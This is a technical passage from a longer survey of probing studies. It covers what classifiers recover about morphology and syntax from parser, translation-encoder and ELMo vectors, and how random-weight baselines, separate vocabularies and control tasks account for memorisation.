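Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They gave the oracle a mechanism that weights the morphological features of each word a noun might attach to. In Czech and Russian, when the noun was nominative, the parser put its weight on the candidate's gender and number. Verbs in these languages agree with their subjects in number and, in the past tense, in gender, so gender is of some use in finding a subject's verb. Perhaps the lower BiLSTM layer uses gender to match nouns with verbs, and the upper layer no longer needs to carry it. The published scores cover only the output of both layers, so they can't confirm this.

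Probes on the token vectors also score lower than they could from word identity alone. In Czech, a table of counts predicts gender with 92.9% accuracy, while a probe on the token vectors reaches 71.2%. A probe that could recognise the word from its token vector would do about as well as the counts, so the recurrent layers must have made both the word and its gender hard to recover.

The character-level parser makes good but incomplete use of the sentence to represent case. Vania and colleagues trained a separate tagger, with the same kind of encoder, to predict case directly. It reached 95.2% in Czech, 95.9% in Russian and 90.8% in German, 5 to 10 points above the probes on the parser's token vectors, so the sentences contained more evidence about case than the probes could recover from the parser.

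This shortfall shows in the parser's mistakes. In *Ein eigenes Gelände gibt es nicht* ("There is no separate site"), *Gelände* is the object, but the parser labelled it as the subject. The word appeared in the training data as nominative, accusative and dative, and the oracle, which receives the case, parsed the sentence correctly. Vania and colleagues inspected 21 German indirect objects that the parser mislabelled and judged that knowing the case would probably have corrected 20 of them. These errors are some independent evidence that the probes measured something relevant to parsing.

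### Part of speech and morphology in translation encoders

In a recurrent translation system, an encoder reads the source sentence and produces a token vector for each word. A decoder then generates the translation word by word, using a weighted average of the encoder's vectors at each step. This mechanism is called attention.

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, probed two-layer LSTM encoders that they had trained on translated TED talks. Some systems took type vectors as input, while others took character vectors, which a convolutional network computed by applying the same filters to every six-letter stretch of a word. The probes had one hidden layer and predicted either a word's part of speech or its whole morphological tag, a single label that combines all the word's features. Arabic had 1,969 such labels.

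Character input gave better token vectors in every language. When systems translated into English and automatic taggers supplied the labels, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 89.6% to 95.4% in Arabic, from 75.7% to 79.1% in Czech, from 93.5% to 94.6% in German and from 94.6% to 95.6% in French. Accuracy on whole morphological tags in Arabic rose from 67.7% to 81.7%.

Much of the gain from character input on Arabic comes from words that had not occurred in training. In the system translating into Hebrew, character input improved part-of-speech accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on these words. Word-type and character input did almost equally well on frequent words. Access to spelling also seems to help probes recognize the Arabic definite article, the prefix *al-*. They often mistook nouns with the article for nouns without it when given type vectors, but hardly ever when given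 character vectors.

These comparisons are between two separately trained networks. To see where within a network the information arises, Belinkov and colleagues also probed the vectors before the encoder and after each of its layers. The table gives their results for German and French, in per cent.

| Task | Input | Before the encoder | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, German | Type vectors | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
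| Part of speech, German | Character vectors | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| Part of speech, French | Type vectors | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Part of speech, French | Character vectors | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Whole tags, German | Type vectors | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Whole tags, German | Character vectors | 88.8 | 91.2 | 90.5 |

Accuracy is already high before the encoder, rises by two or three points in the first layer and falls slightly in the second. The rise is about the same for both kinds of input, which suggests that the first layer adds information from the sentence. If it were mainly making up for missing information about spelling, it should have helped the systems with type vectors more. In Czech the gains were smaller. With type vectors, accuracy was 76.3% before the encoder, 77.0% in the first layer and 75.7% in the second.

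Belinkov and colleagues suggest that lower layers represent the structure of words and higher layers represent their meaning, since the second layer improved the translations but not the morphological scores. Their later results for systems translating from English only partly support this. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked in the first of four layers when the target language was Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but in the fourth when it was Spanish or French.

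In those later experiments, Belinkov and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the recurrent layers draw on context by comparing encoders that read only from left to right with bidirectional ones. The type vectors scored the same in both, at 87.9% on part of speech and about 82% on semantic tags. After the first layer, the bidirectional encoders scored 93.3% on part of speech and 91.3% on semantic tags, compared with 92.0% and 87.8% for the left-to-right encoders. Since the type vectors scored the same, the improvement most likely comes from the words to the right.

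The information in a token vector also depends on how the rest of the network uses the vector. When Belinkov and colleagues removed attention from an Arabic–English system, part-of-speech accuracy on the encoder's vectors fell from 89.6% to 74.1%. Without attention, the decoder receives only a summary of the sentence, so training does less to make each position keep information about its own word. Accuracy on the decoder's vectors in an English–Arabic system fell much less, from 86.7% to 85.5%, according to the corrected version of the paper, which revises the decoder results.

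The high scores before the encoder are harder to interpret. The 2017 study compared its results only with the most frequent label overall. In the later experiments on English, the type vectors scored below the per-word baseline. A score of 91% or 92% on German or French type vectors may therefore mean only that the probe learned each word's usual tag.

*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019), a larger follow-up, applies the stricter baseline to whole morphological tags. Its encoders read the sentence letter by letter, so they have no static word vector to compare with. Their recurrent states predict the tags more accurately than the baseline, with accuracies of 80.5% against 68.3% in German, 85.2% against 70.4% in Czech, 87.7% against 74.8% in Russian and 88.2% against 84.7% in French.

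Some of this lead comes from words the baseline had never seen, whose endings a network can still use. But such words made up only 4.4% of the German test data, 6.1% of the Czech and 6.6% of the Russian. Even if the baseline got all of them wrong and the probes got all of them right, they would leave at least six points of the lead unexplained in each language. Context is the most plausible source of the rest, although spelling can also help with words too rare for reliable counts.

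### French words that the probe had not seen

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, designed a stricter test. They trained systems to translate the same 1.3 million French sentences into Italian, German and English. They gave the systems only type vectors as input, to find out what a network learns from how words are used rather than how they are spelled. They compared these vectors, which had 1,000 dimensions each, with the output of the encoder's third and final LSTM layer.

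They trained a separate linear probe for each property: number and gender for nouns and adjectives, and tense for verbs. They took the labels from a dictionary of French word forms and excluded every word with more than one possible label for the property being probed.

Bisazza and Tump also randomly split the 30,000-word vocabulary in half, training the probes on words from one half and testing them on words from the other. They took this precaution after finding that probes could learn even random labels from type vectors when the same words appeared in training and testing. They repeated each experiment with five different splits and averaged the results.

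Under these conditions, the type vectors did no better than the majority baseline on any of the three properties, while the recurrent states did clearly better on all three. The recurrent states' scores were highest for number, followed by tense, and averaged 68% for gender. The type vectors of frequent words did as poorly as those of rare ones, so a lack of training data cannot be the main reason. Bisazza and Tump found this surprising, because Köhn had recovered morphology well from French vectors trained on plain text. They conclude that the encoder captures these properties only in context.

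In French, the words around a noun often show whether it is singular or plural. In *les arbres sont hauts* ("the trees are tall"), the article, the verb and the adjective all show that *arbres* is plural. An encoder that has just read *les* can mark the next noun as plural without having stored anything about that noun.

Another explanation, which the study does not rule out, is that the type vectors contain each word's number or gender in a form that differs from word to word. The translation system was trained on all 30,000 words, so its recurrent layers could have learned to convert these forms into a common one. A probe trained on half the vocabulary would then fail on the type vectors and succeed on the recurrent states, even if the information came from the word itself. A small non-linear probe gave results consistent with the linear ones, but it was also trained on only half the words.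 Running the encoder on isolated words, or on sentences where nothing agrees with the noun, would help separate the two explanations.

The probes on type vectors also had fewer distinct training examples than the probes on recurrent states, because every token of *arbres* has the same type vector but a different recurrent state. They could learn from at most 15,000 different vectors, and in practice only from those for nouns and adjectives, or for verbs. With 1,000 numbers per vector, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in so few examples and then fail on new words. This may have hidden a weak regularity in the type vectors, though a strong one should still have appeared.

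### Why the results differ

The main differences between the designs are as follows.

| | Vania and colleagues | Belinkov and colleagues, 2017 | Bisazza and Tump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Parser | Translation encoder | Translation encoder |
| Input | Characters and part-of-speech tags | Words or characters | Words |
| Words with several possible labels | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Test words in the probe's training data | Many | Most | None |
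| Labels | Separate features and whole tags | Whole tags | Separate features |
| Probe | One hidden layer | One hidden layer | Linear |
| Baseline | Per word | Overall majority | Overall majority |

How each study divided its vocabulary between training and testing probably explains most of the disagreement about type vectors. Belinkov and colleagues let the same words appear in both, so their probes could memorise the tag for each vector. Such a probe would score well even if the vectors of plural nouns had nothing in common. Bisazza and Tump tested their probes on words that were not in the training set, so the probes could succeed only if words with the same tag had similarities in their vectors. Both results can be correct, because type vectors in a translation system can identify words well enough for a probe to memorise their tags without grouping the words by number or gender.

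Character input explains why the parser's static vectors did so well on gender when the French ones failed. Czech and Russian nouns often show their gender in the ending, and character vectors represent similar endings similarly. The probes of Vania and colleagues had also seen many of the test words, so memorisation may have helped. But it can't have been essential, because the Finnish character vectors did well even though almost half the test words were probably new. Dividing the vocabulary between training and test sets would probably have lowered the parser's scores much less than the scores of a system with only type vectors.

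Removing ambiguous words also affects the scores of the contextual vectors. In the parser, the score for case is higher on the token vector than on the input vector because the sentence shows which case an ambiguous form stands for. If Vania and colleagues had excluded forms like *pis'mo*, Czech and Russian case would probably have behaved like Finnish case, with a high score on the input vector and a lower one on the token vector. Bisazza and Tump did exclude such words, so the advantage of their recurrent states cannot come from resolving ambiguity. This makes the advantage more striking, but it also means that the study does not measure how well the states resolve ambiguity, which is one of the main uses of context.

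Accuracy on whole tags can hide opposite changes in individual features, as Bisazza and Tump pointed out in criticising the earlier work. A probe gets a whole tag right only if it gets every feature right. In the Czech parser, accuracy on whole tags fell from 72.5% to 58.1%, even though accuracy on case rose. In the German parser, accuracy on whole tags rose from 34.3% to 63.6%. The small gains that Belinkov and colleagues report for German whole tags could likewise combine a large gain in one feature with a loss in another.

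The tests only partly explain why the translation and parser results differ. Belinkov and colleagues' Czech translation systems with character input scored 78.3% before the encoder and between 79% and 81% after it. Their Czech labels were called part-of-speech tags, but there were 368 of them, so they must have recorded much more than word class. The Czech parser also used characters and kept ambiguous words, yet its accuracy on whole tags fell by 14 points. The label sets differ, but the network's task is a more likely reason for the opposite results. A translation encoder has to preserve enough about each word, including its number and tense, for the decoder to choose an equivalent. A parser only has to determine how words attach to each other, so it can lose information about which noun it has read as long as it keeps the noun's role.

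In translation systems, the target language also affects how much morphological information the vectors contain, although studies disagree about how. Belinkov and colleagues found that Arabic token vectors were most informative when the system translated into English, less when it translated into German, and least when it translated into Hebrew, whose morphology resembles that of Arabic. Bisazza and Tump found no such advantage for English. The target language had a significant effect only on gender, which was most predictable when translating into Italian and least when translating into English, where nouns have no grammatical gender. Using a modified Italian without gender marking, they confirmed that the marking mattered more than the similarity of the languages.

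Whole tags may again be part of the reason, since they cannot show an effect confined to gender. The amount of training data matters too. In their later experiments on English, Belinkov and colleagues used ten times as much data as in 2017 and found that most target languages changed the scores by only about half a point. When they trained on only 200,000 sentences, the differences were one to two points, close to those in the original study. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* reproduces the advantage of English for Arabic whole tags, but acknowledges the conflict with Bisazza and Tump and calls for a more thorough study.

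## ELMo compared with its own character layer

ELMo, a language model released in early 2018, computes one vector per word from the word's letters alone and passes it to the recurrent layers. A probe on that vector therefore has access to everything the recurrent layers receive about the word. In the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues, by contrast, the recurrent layer received two static vectors for each word, but each probe read only one of them. The parser of Vania and colleagues mixed part-of-speech tags into its input.

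### A character layer under two recurrent layers

In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo ("Embeddings from Language Models") to supply ready-made word vectors to other programs. It combines two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. Both use the same character layer, which applies 2,048 filters to short stretches of letters and compresses the result to a vector of 512 numbers.

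Each direction then has two stacked LSTM layers, each of which also outputs 512 numbers per word. Joining the two directions gives a token vector of 1,024 numbers at each layer. The forward LSTMs never receive the output of the backward ones, so a token vector holds the left and right context side by side, and the probe has to combine them. A direct connection adds the first layer's output to the second layer's, so information can easily pass upwards.

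ELMo was trained on about 30 million sentences, mostly news, so poorly trained vectors are less of a worry than in the parser experiments, which used a treebank. ELMo's training text also had no grammatical labels, so the network had no supervision resembling the probing tasks, whereas the parser had learned to label objects before it was probed for transitivity.

The character layer mainly encodes spelling. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested the character layer of a four-layer version of ELMo on analogies. It solved 74.2% of the grammatical ones ("bird is to birds as goat is to goats") but only 11.5% of those about meaning ("Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway"). GloVe vectors, which are type vectors learned from a very large collection of web text, solved 77.9% of the grammatical analogies and 79.2% of those about meaning. Vectors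 that recorded only which short letter sequences a word contains solved 72.3% and 0.5%, so training had added little beyond the letters.

### The same probe on the character layer and the full model

In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of probe on the character layer and on the full model. The probe takes the vectors of one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label for them. For "Mary pushed John", it might have to predict from the vectors for *pushed* and *Mary* that Mary does the pushing. It compresses each vector to 256 numbers, forms a weighted average over the words in each stretch, and passes the result through a small neural network. The compression reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of longer vectors.

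For the full model, the probe's input is a weighted sum of all three layers:

$$v_i = \gamma\,(s_0 h_{i,0} + s_1 h_{i,1} + s_2 h_{i,2})$$

Here $h_{i,0}$ is the character vector of word $i$, and $h_{i,1}$ and $h_{i,2}$ are its token vectors from the two recurrent layers. The weights $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ sum to 1, and $\gamma$ scales the whole vector. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo frozen but learned these four numbers together with the probe, separately for each task.

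The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds. The last column gives the gain as a share of the difference between the character layer's score and 100.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Character layer | Full ELMo | Gain | Relative error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Class of a word | 90.4 | 96.7 | 6.3 | 66% |
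| Constituents | Type of a phrase, such as noun phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50% |
| Dependencies | Grammatical link between a word and its head | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.6 | 69% |
| Entities | Whether a name refers to a person, place and so on | 92.0 | 95.6 | 3.5 | 44% |
| Semantic roles, core | Who did what to whom | 73.6 | 92.6 | 19.0 | 72% |
| Semantic roles, other | Purpose, cause, negation and similar | 75.4 | 84.1 | 8.8 | 36% |
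| Coreference, OntoNotes | Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 8.7 | 35% |
| Semantic proto-roles, SPR1 | Properties of a participant, such as awareness | 80.1 | 84.8 | 4.7 | 24% |
| Semantic proto-roles, SPR2 | The same, on other texts | 82.1 | 83.1 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Coreference, Winograd | What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 54.3 | 53.5 | −0.8 | −2% |
| Relations | Relation between two things, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 22.1 | 50% |

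Absolute gain and relative error reduction rank the tasks differently. On part of speech, ELMo gains 6.3 points over its character layer, less than half its gain on constituents. But the character layer was already within 9.6 points of a perfect score on part of speech, so the full model removes two thirds of the remaining error, compared with half for constituents. Relative error reduction accounts for a high starting score, which matters for tasks where the word alone nearly determines the answer. However, it also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Annotators can reasonably disagree on some judgements, such as whether a participant was aware of an event. For these tasks, the highest achievable score is probably lower, and relative error reduction understates the improvement.

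Tenney and colleagues conclude that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. Their best evidence comes from semantic roles. The character layer does about equally well on core and other roles, but adding context helps more than twice as much on core roles, which correspond closely to subjects and objects.

The relations task does not fit the pattern. It was meant to require reasoning about meaning, yet it shows the largest gain in points. Often a single word indicates the relation, as *caused* does for cause and effect. When Tenney and colleagues gave the character-layer probe an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it achieved more than 70% of the gain.

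The small change on SPR2 is borderline and the drop on Winograd is well within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point for the proto-role tasks and ±3 for Winograd. Both Winograd scores are also close to chance. Both tasks had few training examples, about 4,900 for SPR2 and 1,800 for Winograd, compared with 2.1 million for part of speech. But the relations task showed a large gain with only 6,900 examples, so a small training set does not by itself rule one out.

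The character-layer probe is also only roughly "without context", because it takes the vectors of every word in the phrase for a constituent and of both words for a dependency.

The recurrent layers can improve on the character layer without using context, by adding facts about the word itself that the character layer hardly represents, such as that *Oslo* is a city. Some of the improvement on entities may come from such facts. Running ELMo on names without their sentences would help to measure how much, but the study did not do this.

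### Random weights above the character layer

Even an untrained recurrent layer mixes information from neighbouring words into each token vector, and a probe can learn to use that information. Part of the gain over the character layer could therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from anything it learned about language.

Tenney and colleagues separated the effect of ELMo's architecture from that of its learned weights by keeping the trained character layer and replacing every weight above it with random orthonormal matrices. Such matrices (when square) rotate a vector without stretching it, so they scramble information but lose little. This network did significantly better than the character layer alone. Over all the tasks, the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of full ELMo's gain over the character layer, and the architecture for the rest.

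The split varies greatly between tasks. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the experiment on seven of the tasks, probing individual layers instead of a weighted sum. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows how much of the trained layer's gain the random layer achieves.

| Task | Character layer | First recurrent layer, random | First recurrent layer, trained | Random layer's share of the gain |
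|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% |
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% |
| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% |

On dependencies, relations and part of speech, about two thirds of the gain from static to token vector appears even when the recurrent layer is untrained. This is a serious problem for any study that treats the gain as evidence of what a network has learned. Voita and Titov see it as a flaw in accuracy as a measure, because a probe may reach similar accuracy on the trained and untrained networks with very different amounts of effort.

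Untrained networks do so well partly because of how much labelled data the probe is given. Zhang and Bowman compared trained bidirectional language models with an LSTM encoder whose parameters were all random, including the type vectors. They trained probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of their labelled sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the better recurrent layer, with the language model trained on 63 million sentences.

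| Task and labelled data | Per-word baseline | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network is only three points behind the trained model on part of speech and eight on supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network does no better than a table of counts on supertags and clearly worse on part of speech. The trained model loses little on part of speech with this reduction in data, and about nine points on supertags.

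Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network were identifying nearby words and memorising the labels that went with each combination, a strategy that requires many examples. To check whether the network retained information about nearby words, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of positions away from a set of about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network.

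Training therefore seems to replace some of the detail about nearby words with more useful grammatical information. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the trained models' success is not due only to memorised neighbours. The result does show that these models' lead over the untrained network comes from something else, but probes on them may still use neighbouring words to some extent, since the trained vectors still identify many of those words.

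Results for static vectors depend on the amount of labelled data in the same way. With all the labelled sentences, random type vectors scored 90.2% on part of speech and the trained language model's type vectors scored 90.6%. With 1% of the sentences, they scored about 79% and 89.7%. When labels are plentiful, a probe can memorise the usual tag for each random vector, so the quality of the type vectors hardly affects its accuracy.

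The type of probe matters too. In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) applied linear probes to an entirely untrained ELMo. Averaged over their target tasks, its character layer scored 52.1 and its recurrent layers only about 39. In the trained ELMo, the average rose from 64.4 at the character layer to 79.1 at the first recurrent layer. For these probes, passing the character vectors through random recurrent layers made them less useful. How much the architecture contributes therefore depends on whether the probe is strong enough, and has enough examples, to recover the information that a random network has mixed together.

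The comparison is still worth making, because a network with random weights is a much stricter baseline than guessing. A model can beat guessing because of structure that was already present in its input, and a randomised copy of the same architecture accounts for that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the random baseline for this reason.

### A window of neighbouring words

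Tenney and colleagues' other added baseline tests how much nearby words can account for ELMo's advantage. ELMo's recurrent layers can in principle carry information across a whole sentence, but many grammatical labels depend on a neighboring word or two. In *the run*, for instance, the article is enough to show that *run* is a noun. Tenney and colleagues therefore added a filter to the character-layer probe so that it also uses the character vectors of adjacent words. If full ELMo still outperforms this probe, the difference is more likely to come from more distant words.

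Averaged over the tasks, a window of one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the character layer and full ELMo, and a window of two words on each side closed 79%. The wider window matched ELMo on constituents and captured 80 to 90% of its gain on part of speech, dependencies and core semantic roles. ELMo kept a larger lead on coreference, the other semantic roles and proto-roles. Its gains on these tasks are smaller, but a larger share of them seems to depend on distant words.

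Learned weights account for over 70% of the gain over the character layer, and a simple window recovers about as much. These results are compatible because the two percentages measure different things, and for the same reason they can't be added together. The window probe learns from the labels how to use the neighbouring words, so its result shows that nearby words are sufficient for much of the improvement, given training on the task. The random network mixes in those words without having learned how to use them, and this produces little of the improvement.

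The window result also does not prove that ELMo relied on the nearest words, because distant words may contain the same evidence. Breaking down the dependency scores by distance gives more direct evidence. As the number of words between a word and its head rose from zero to eight, full ELMo's score fell by only 7 points, while the scores of the window probes and the random network dropped quickly. Training evidently taught the recurrent layers to carry grammatical information over distances at which a random network loses it.

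### Losses that the mixture hides

The weighted sum limits what the main comparison can show. If the recurrent layers are useless for a task, the probe can set $s_0$ to 1 and the other two weights to 0, which leaves only the character vector. The full model therefore can't score lower than its character layer, except through noise or imperfect training.

Probes on the parsers predicted agreement and Czech gender less accurately after the recurrent layers than before them. If ELMo's recurrent layers lost information in the same way, the scores for full ELMo would not show it, because the probe could still use the information in $h_{i,0}$.

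Liu and colleagues probed ELMo's layers separately and found that accuracy fell with each recurrent layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two words refer to the same entity. Accuracy was 72.9% on the character layer, 71.3% on the first recurrent layer and 68.5% on the second. It was 73.2% on the weighted sum of the layers, so anyone who looked only at the sum would have reported a small gain from context. The gap between the sum and the recurrent layers was larger in the untrained ELMo, where the sum scored 54.4 on average and the two recurrent layers scored about 39.

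On most tasks, scores rise from the character layer to the first recurrent layer, then fall by a smaller amount at the second. For the type of dependency between two words, linear probes scored 82.1% on the character layer, 96.1% on the first recurrent layer and 94.7% on the second. In the paper that introduced ELMo, Peters and colleagues also found that part-of-speech accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.8% between the recurrent layers, but the score for distinguishing the senses of a word rose from 67.4 to 69.0. Liu and colleagues found that the second layer was better for ELMo's own task of predicting words. They suggest that the upper layer loses some general information as it specialises in prediction. As with the parsers, the information may still be present but harder to extract.

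A probe with access to both the character vector and the token vectors is useful for testing whether the recurrent layers add anything that the character vector lacks. This approach was later developed into a method called conditional probing. To test whether the recurrent layers preserve information, researchers have to probe those layers without the character vector.

The losses can be large in a network trained for narrower purposes. In *A Hierarchical Multi-task Approach for Learning Embeddings from Semantic Tasks*, Sanh, Wolf and Ruder (2018) trained one model on four tasks: recognising names, detecting mentions of entities, linking mentions of the same entity and extracting relations. Each task has its own BiLSTM encoder above a shared base of word vectors. Sanh and colleagues combined the vectors of each sentence into one and probed it for ten properties, including sentence length,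 tense and whether the subject is singular or plural.

In all ten tests, probes scored higher on the averaged base vectors than on any of the four encoders. The encoders' sentence vectors used the largest value in each position instead of the average. When the base vectors were combined the same way, probes still scored highest on them in nine of the ten tests. Accuracy in identifying the subject's number was 88.5% on the averaged base vectors and between 60.1% and 83.0% on the encoders. For identifying which of a set of words the sentence contained, accuracy was 70.0% on the averaged base vectors, compared with at most 11.0% on the encoders.

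The base vectors in this model include ELMo vectors alongside GloVe and character vectors, so they are not static, and the experiment does not compare words with context. Swaps of two neighbouring words can be detected from these base vectors with 81.4% accuracy, whereas averaged static vectors give 50.8%, which is close to chance. The experiment shows that BiLSTM layers can discard much of their input when it isn't needed for their task. The design made this easy because every encoder also receives the base vectors directly, so lower encoders don't have to preserve them for higher ones.

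## What the test classifier can learn by itself from words and their neighbours

A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on what it learns from them as well as on what the vectors contain. With static vectors, it can do well by memorising each word's label. Probes on the type vectors of translation systems may have done this.

### Random labels and separate vocabularies

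Bisazza and Tump tested how well probes can memorise arbitrary labels. They randomly split their French vocabulary in half, gave each half a different label, and trained probes to predict the labels from a translation system's type vectors. A linear probe reached 86% accuracy and a non-linear one 98%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The linear probe's score is less surprising than it looks, because a probe can be right most of the time just by memorising the labels of the most frequent words. Each vector had 1,000 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of 1,000 vectors, provided that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The vocabulary had 30,000 words, but the thousand most frequent ones make up most of an ordinary text.

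Their remedy, separate vocabularies for training and testing, removes any benefit from memorising, but it leaves about half of the tokens in each set unused. The result of a single split also depends on which vocabulary the most frequent words fall into. The test makes little sense for some words, such as articles and auxiliaries, because a language has only a few of them and many are irregular. A probe can't be expected to classify *the* from what it has learned about other words.

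For token vectors, the separation is also incomplete. As *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) points out, words from the test half still occur in the training sentences. The probe is never trained on their vectors, but it is trained on their neighbours' vectors, which may contain information about those words.

The same paper proposes measuring memorisation instead of preventing it. The method randomly divides the labelled sentences into two halves and trains the probe on only one. Some words then occur only in the training half ("seen" words) and others only in the unused half ("unseen" words). Because the split is random, the two groups should be equal in frequency and difficulty. If the probe is more accurate on the seen words, the difference is due to memorisation.

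The paper applies this method to part of speech in a Czech–English translation system. The system is a transformer, which combines words through attention instead of recurrence, but its type vectors are also static. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest sets of labelled sentences.

| Vectors and probe | Seen words, 50 sentences | Unseen words, 50 sentences | Seen words, 30,000 sentences | Unseen words, 30,000 sentences |
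|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type vectors, linear | 98.5 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Token vectors, linear | 90.5 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 |
| Type vectors, one hidden layer | 98.5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 94.2 |
| Token vectors, one hidden layer | 97.7 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 96.1 |

Memorisation adds between 4 and 24 points to the scores of the type vectors but less than 5 to those of the token vectors, which is enough to reverse the comparison between them. With 50 sentences and a linear probe, the type vectors lead by 8 points on seen words and trail by 13 on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences and a hidden layer, they are level or slightly ahead on seen words and about 2 points behind on unseen ones. Most words in an ordinary test set also occur in the training set, so a researcher could easily conclude that the encoder had added no information about part of speech, or had even lost some.

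The method works only for fairly rare words. A word that occurs in $k$ training sentences has roughly a $(1/2)^k$ chance of being missing from the half used for training, or about one in a thousand for a word in ten sentences. The method therefore can't show how much a probe memorises about common verbs or auxiliaries.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept all the words and randomised the labels instead. For part of speech, they gave each word type a random tag from the 45 used in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English news text. The probability of drawing each tag matched its share of the real data. Every token of a word received the same tag in every sentence, so *run* might always be labelled a preposition and *of* an adverb. They trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels and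 tested it on other sentences.

The random tags follow no pattern, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that were not in the training data. The highest possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word occurred in training, plus a few correct guesses on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results, in per cent, for vectors from ELMo's first recurrent layer.

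| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, part-of-speech tagging. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on that task and by 21.6 points on the random tags. The extra capacity therefore mainly helps the probe memorise, and cutting the layer to 10 units barely lowers part-of-speech accuracy. The linear probe also memorises a lot, since it gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

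Researchers usually limited their probes with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe's input during training. Dropout didn't help here, where a probe with one hidden layer had a selectivity of 4.1 with it. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights all worked better.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for predicting which word another word depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on these random rules (93.0%) than on real dependencies (92.3%), giving a selectivity of −0.7.

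The probe with a hidden layer often gave the plural label to singular proper nouns ending in *-s*, such as *Systems* in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the stronger probe combined two separate clues in the vector, a plural-looking ending and the signs of a proper noun, into a category that ELMo may not represent.

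Most of the experiments on parsers and translation systems used probes with one hidden layer, so memorisation may have raised their scores for static vectors. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the high score for Finnish agreement in the parser of de Lhoneux and colleagues, because most verb forms in that treebank are rare.

### Which layer has part of speech

Several studies had found that classifiers predict part of speech slightly better from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, and had concluded that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared the selectivity of the two layers and of an untrained BiLSTM that takes ELMo's trained character vectors as input. The control-task scores in the table are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

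| Vectors | Part of speech, linear | Control task, linear | Selectivity, linear | Part of speech, hidden layer | Control task, hidden layer | Selectivity, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The first layer gives the highest accuracy, and the second gives almost the same accuracy as an untrained network that has learned nothing about context. However, the second layer clearly has the highest selectivity, and the untrained network has the lowest. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes predict part of speech partly by recognising the word, which is easier from the first layer. If so, a probe would have to rely more on something ELMo learned about word classes to reach 96.6% on the second layer.

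Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to name a word from its own ELMo vector. The probes named 85.0% of words correctly from the character layer, 81.5% from the first recurrent layer and 72.9% from the second. This is direct evidence that the second layer contains less information than the other two about which word it represents.

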